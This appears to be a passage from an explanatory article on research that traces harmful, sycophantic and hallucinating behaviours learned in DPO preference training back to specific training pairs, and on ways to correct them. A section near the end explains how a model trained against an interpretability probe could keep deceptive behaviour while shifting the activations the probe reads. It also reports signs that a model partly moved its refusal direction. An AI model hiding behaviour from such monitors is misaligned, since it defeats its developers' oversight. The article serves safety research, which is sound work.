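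Swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered harmful responses, to 4.96%, probably because wrong labels weaken everything that DPO teaches, including the fault. Accuracy on the maths benchmark GSM8K fell from 72.5% to 68.5% in that run, and to 68.2% when the swapped pairs came from the activation ranking. Swapping lowered harmful responses more than removal did, by 1.71 points for random pairs and 1.20 points for flagged ones, so the experiment does not show that the model gained anything from the extra examples of refusal. Removing the flagged pairs is the safer choice because it left maths accuracy intact, at 72.9%, and added fewer needless refusals.

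The largest reduction in harmful responses came from removing all data from certain language models. Xiao and Aranguri identified the four models whose accepted responses were most over-represented among the top 3,000 pairs, then removed every pair containing a response from any of them. The best version scored each pair by its closest match among the 150 separate vectors, and it reduced harmful responses to 1.17%. But those four models wrote 92,622 accepted responses, so the run removed at least a quarter of the dataset. The four models picked using the toxicity judge wrote only 32,099. Removing the pairs from four randomly chosen models would show how much of the benefit comes from training on less data.

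Cost is the method's clearest advantage. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with activation differences, $320 with LESS and $500 with the language-model toxicity judge. These figures exclude the search for the 150 prompts, for which Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 candidates and sampled each one 400 times. LESS used the same prompts, but the judge needs none, so the full cost difference between the judge and activation differences is smaller than these figures imply.

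Xiao and Aranguri also applied the clustering to OLMo 3, which Ai2 released during their work. They found a group of harmful role-play prompts on which DPO had raised the rate of harmful responses from 39.3% to 70.0%. They did not retrain OLMo 3. A second group of researchers has examined the model's preference data, Dolci, in more detail.

### Flagging data before training

The method used on OLMo 2 can be applied only after training, because it needs prompts on which the model's behaviour has changed. *Persona Vectors* (2025) had already introduced a way to flag data before training for a named trait, such as sycophancy. Its measure, the Projection Difference, compares each training response with the model's own response. A high average over a dataset predicts that training will strengthen the trait, and the individual scores show which examples are responsible. Xiao and Aranguri compute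 their vector d from a similar comparison, but use the rejected response instead of the model's own.

But someone has to name the trait first, and an average can hide a small group of bad examples. If 1% of examples have a difference of 2.5 and the rest have none, the average is only 0.025.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, search over a whole dictionary of SAE features instead of a named trait. They work mainly with Dolci, which has about 260,000 preference pairs, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had fine-tuned on Dolci's separate SFT data. Their SAE has about 65,000 features. The method predicts what DPO will change as follows:

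1. Group the features that tend to fire together. This gives 814 feature groups, each meant to represent a broader concept than a single feature does.
2. Group the training pairs by the concepts that appear in either response, ignoring which response is the preferred one.
3. For each pair and each feature group, calculate whether the group fires more in the preferred response or the rejected one.
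4. Compare the average result inside each group of pairs with the average over all other pairs.
5. Keep a result only if it has the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

The score in step 3 is

u = (1/m) Σ_g (1[c_g > 0.01] − 1[r_g > 0.01])

Here m is the number of features in the group, and c_g and r_g are the shares of tokens in the preferred and rejected responses on which feature g fires. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a refusal group has four features. One fires in both responses, two fire only in the rejected response, and one fires in neither. The score is (0 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = −0.5.

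If the average score is −0.30 for pairs about fictional crimes and +0.05 for other pairs, the difference is −0.35, and the method predicts that DPO will make the model refuse less often in such stories. The method compares against other pairs because preferred responses may be longer throughout the dataset, which would make many features look preferred. Step 2 ignores the preference labels because using them would gather pairs in which the refusal was rejected, and step 4 would then just find the same pattern again.

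A second version of the method starts from the prompts. It can detect, for instance, that preferred responses contain more praise when the user proposes a speculative physics theory, even if they don't in general.

### What the predictions were tested on

Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model with DPO. They generated responses to Dolci prompts before and after training, and measured how much each feature group's activity had changed. Predictions from the first version of the method accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes between feature groups (R² = 0.9).

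*Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's summary of research done there, presents this figure as how accurately the method predicts what a model learns, but the test was narrower than that. Its data points are groups of features, not behaviours a user would recognise, and they come from one model trained on one dataset. The prompts also came from that dataset, and the same SAE produced both the predictions and the measurements. A few common concepts that change a lot, such as formatting, can produce a high R² even if the predictions for rare concepts are poor. Since DPO makes a model's responses more like the preferred ones, counting words in the preferred and rejected responses might also predict much of the change, and would make a useful baseline.

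The version that starts from prompts had an R² of 0.58. Many of its prompt groups each make up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, and Bhalla and colleagues expected groups this small to have less visible effects. These cases often matter most to developers because ordinary tests are likely to miss them.

Developers can use even imperfect predictions to decide which training data to inspect. Bhalla and colleagues used the method to find pairs in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request, often because the request was framed as fiction. Safety tests confirmed that DPO had made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In other groups of pairs, the preferred responses praised nonsensical physics or linked to resources on sensitive topics. The trained model's links were almost always invented. Another group contained requests for stories in which characters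 pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred responses included the scene and the rejected ones were refusals, and after DPO the model readily wrote such stories.

These pairs resemble the LMArena votes that Movva and colleagues studied, where users often preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. Both datasets covered refusal, but many of their labels rewarded the wrong response.

### The developer's account

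Ai2 (2026) confirms the main safety finding in its own account of the work. DPO improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of this change to Dolci pairs that preferred compliance, and the rest could come from other pairs or an earlier stage of training.

Ai2 emphasises that the investigation needed more than the finished model. It publishes the individual preferred and rejected responses, checkpoints from between the training stages, the training recipes and a standard set of tests. Goodfire researcher Leon Bergen told Ai2 that the team could change one component and compare the result with the official checkpoints instead of guessing which part of the process was responsible. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo 2 for the same reason. Few developers publish all of this, so outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on most other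 models, although the developers could.

The two studies are not fully independent, because Aranguri works at Goodfire and is also an author of *Anatomy of Post-Training*. Goodfire has a financial interest in the methods' success because it is building them into Silico, its commercial platform for designing models, but it also reports where they failed.

### Changing the data or the training signal

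After finding an unwanted behaviour, Bhalla and colleagues try to stop DPO from teaching it. They compare four methods:

- Data filtering removes the examples, or just the tokens, that show the behaviour.
- Reward shaping reduces the training signal for a pair if the behaviour already explains why one response is preferred.
- Activation steering adds the behaviour's direction to the model's activations during training, so the model has less need to learn it.
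- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the behaviour during training and leaves the instruction out afterwards. The model can then treat the behaviour as something it does only when asked.

Bhalla and colleagues describe all four as ways of "explaining away" a concept. If something else already accounts for the concept in the preferred responses, the model does not have to learn the concept during training.

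Reward shaping shows the idea most clearly. Let Δ measure how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. DPO minimises −ln σ(βΔ), where σ turns a number into a probability and β is a constant. The corrected loss is

loss = −ln σ(βΔ + λs)

where s is the concept's score in the preferred response minus its score in the rejected one, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Bhalla and colleagues derive a loss of this form for scores that they obtain by steering or prompting the starting model, and a score from a probe or an SAE feature can take the same place.

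The size of the training update from a pair is proportional to 1 − σ(βΔ + λs). At the start of training Δ is zero, so without the correction λs this factor is 0.5 for every pair. Suppose the concept is complying with harmful requests. A pair that prefers compliance might have λs = 2, which lowers the factor to 0.12. A pair that prefers refusal might have λs = −2, which raises it to 0.88. Reward shaping therefore reduces the effect of bad pairs, like a soft filter, but it also strengthens the effect of good ones, which filtering cannot do.

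This difference may explain the results on safety. Bhalla and colleagues tested the methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In each model, DPO had reduced refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently restored refusals of harmful requests without also restoring refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of DPO's gain in accuracy. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so they dropped it from this test. The best results in the paper came from changing the loss, not from removing data, although Goodfire credits training on a "debugged dataset" with improving both safety and performance in its summary.

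The methods had trouble isolating one behaviour from related ones. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce bold text, the model often used fewer tables and emojis too. Filtering and reward shaping based on SAE features had fewer side effects than versions based on probes, but reduced formatting less overall. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the SAE divides bold text into several narrower features, such as bold in different file formats, so targeting some of them misses the rest.

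Results were weakest for behaviours tied to particular prompts. Bhalla and colleagues targeted the physics praise, the invented links, the odd fan fiction and a tendency to recognise which benchmark a question came from. All four fell on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and their number stayed above its level before DPO. For each behaviour, they reported the best of the methods they tried, which tends to overstate the reduction a developer should expect from one method.

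### The risk of teaching a model to evade detection

A common objection to these methods is that a model trained against an internal signal may keep the behaviour and change only the activations used to detect it. Suppose a probe detects deception by reading the first of two activations, and deceptive text produces the values (3, 0). If training penalises the probe's reading, the model could stop producing deceptive text. It could also keep producing it with the values (0, 3), which the probe would miss. The second outcome is worse than having no penalty, because the developer can no longer use the probe to detect the deception.

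Bhalla and colleagues found a possible sign of this. They tried to strengthen refusal by steering a model's activations while training it on preferred responses, many of which taught it to comply. After training, adding the refusal direction to the model's activations had less effect than before. Recalculating the direction from the trained model recovered some of the effect, which suggests that the model had partly moved refusal to a different direction. But even the recalculated direction had less effect than the original had before training. The researchers conclude that steering against the data gives a model "an incentive to fight the intervention".

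To address this, they steered towards refusal on the rejected responses instead, so that the steering no longer opposed what the data taught. The results improved, and the refusal direction kept more of its effect. They also argue that reward shaping avoids the problem because it changes only the loss, which leaves the model free to adjust in any way, with no intervention at a particular layer to counteract.

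This reply is persuasive for DPO on fixed data. If the concept score comes from the starting model, s is a fixed number for each pair, and the model being trained cannot lower it by changing its activations. Filtering is safer still, because the detector is used only before training begins. The safety tests also counted refusals in the model's responses, so a model that still tended to comply, but whose activations no longer showed it, would not have scored well.

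The reply is less convincing for reinforcement learning, where the model writes new responses and the detector scores them. Even if the detector is frozen, the model can find wording that it misses. If the detector reads the activations of the model being trained, training can change those activations too. The Qwen Team's penalty on features for unexpected language switching carried this risk, though a switch of language is easy to see in the output. Goodfire suggests using reinforcement learning with feature-based rewards to fix the remaining invented links, and the risk would be greater there. A developer could reduce it by training a second detector on different examples and using that detector only to check the model, not to train it.

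### Harmful examples and absent examples

Attribution works best when the cause of a behaviour is in the data under examination. OLMo 2's preference data contained pairs that rewarded compliance, and removing the most suspicious ones reduced the problem. The fan fiction in Dolci was harder to remove. Bhalla and colleagues filtered the relevant pairs from the DPO data by searching for telltale words, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. In their explanation, the model had already learned the behaviour, and other pairs that rewarded fan fiction in general strengthened it again. Ranking only the DPO pairs would not have led them to the SFT examples.

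Sometimes a model behaves in an unwanted way because its training data lacks certain examples. Suppose a model helps students cheat in exams because no example taught it to refuse. Any attribution method will still rank the examples that exist, and the top ones might be good answers to homework questions, since these resemble help with cheating. Deleting them would make the model worse at homework without teaching it to refuse.

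The methods in both studies would probably not even detect this problem. Xiao and Aranguri look for prompts where DPO changed the response, but this model would help with cheating both before and after DPO. Bhalla and colleagues look for concepts that differ between preferred and rejected responses. If no pair mentions cheating, there is no difference to find, and if both responses in a pair help the student, their features largely cancel out.

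General sycophancy in Bhalla and colleagues' model is close to this case. The model was already very sycophantic before DPO, which changed this only slightly. Outside the physics prompts, they found few pairs in which sycophancy clearly separated the two responses. Strengthening the reward correction only brought sycophancy back to its level before DPO, and very strong corrections reduced general accuracy. A similar correction reliably made the model more playful, which they attribute to a clearer signal for playfulness in the data, though it also reduced accuracy somewhat. To make the model less sycophantic than it was before DPO, a developer would probably need new pairs in which the preferred response politely disagrees with the user.

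Feature coverage can help a developer choose a remedy. If the features for cheating fire on many training examples, the developer can read those examples, check their labels and use attribution to find the most harmful ones. If the features never fire at any stage of post-training, and a probe also finds no examples, the developer should write some and retrain.
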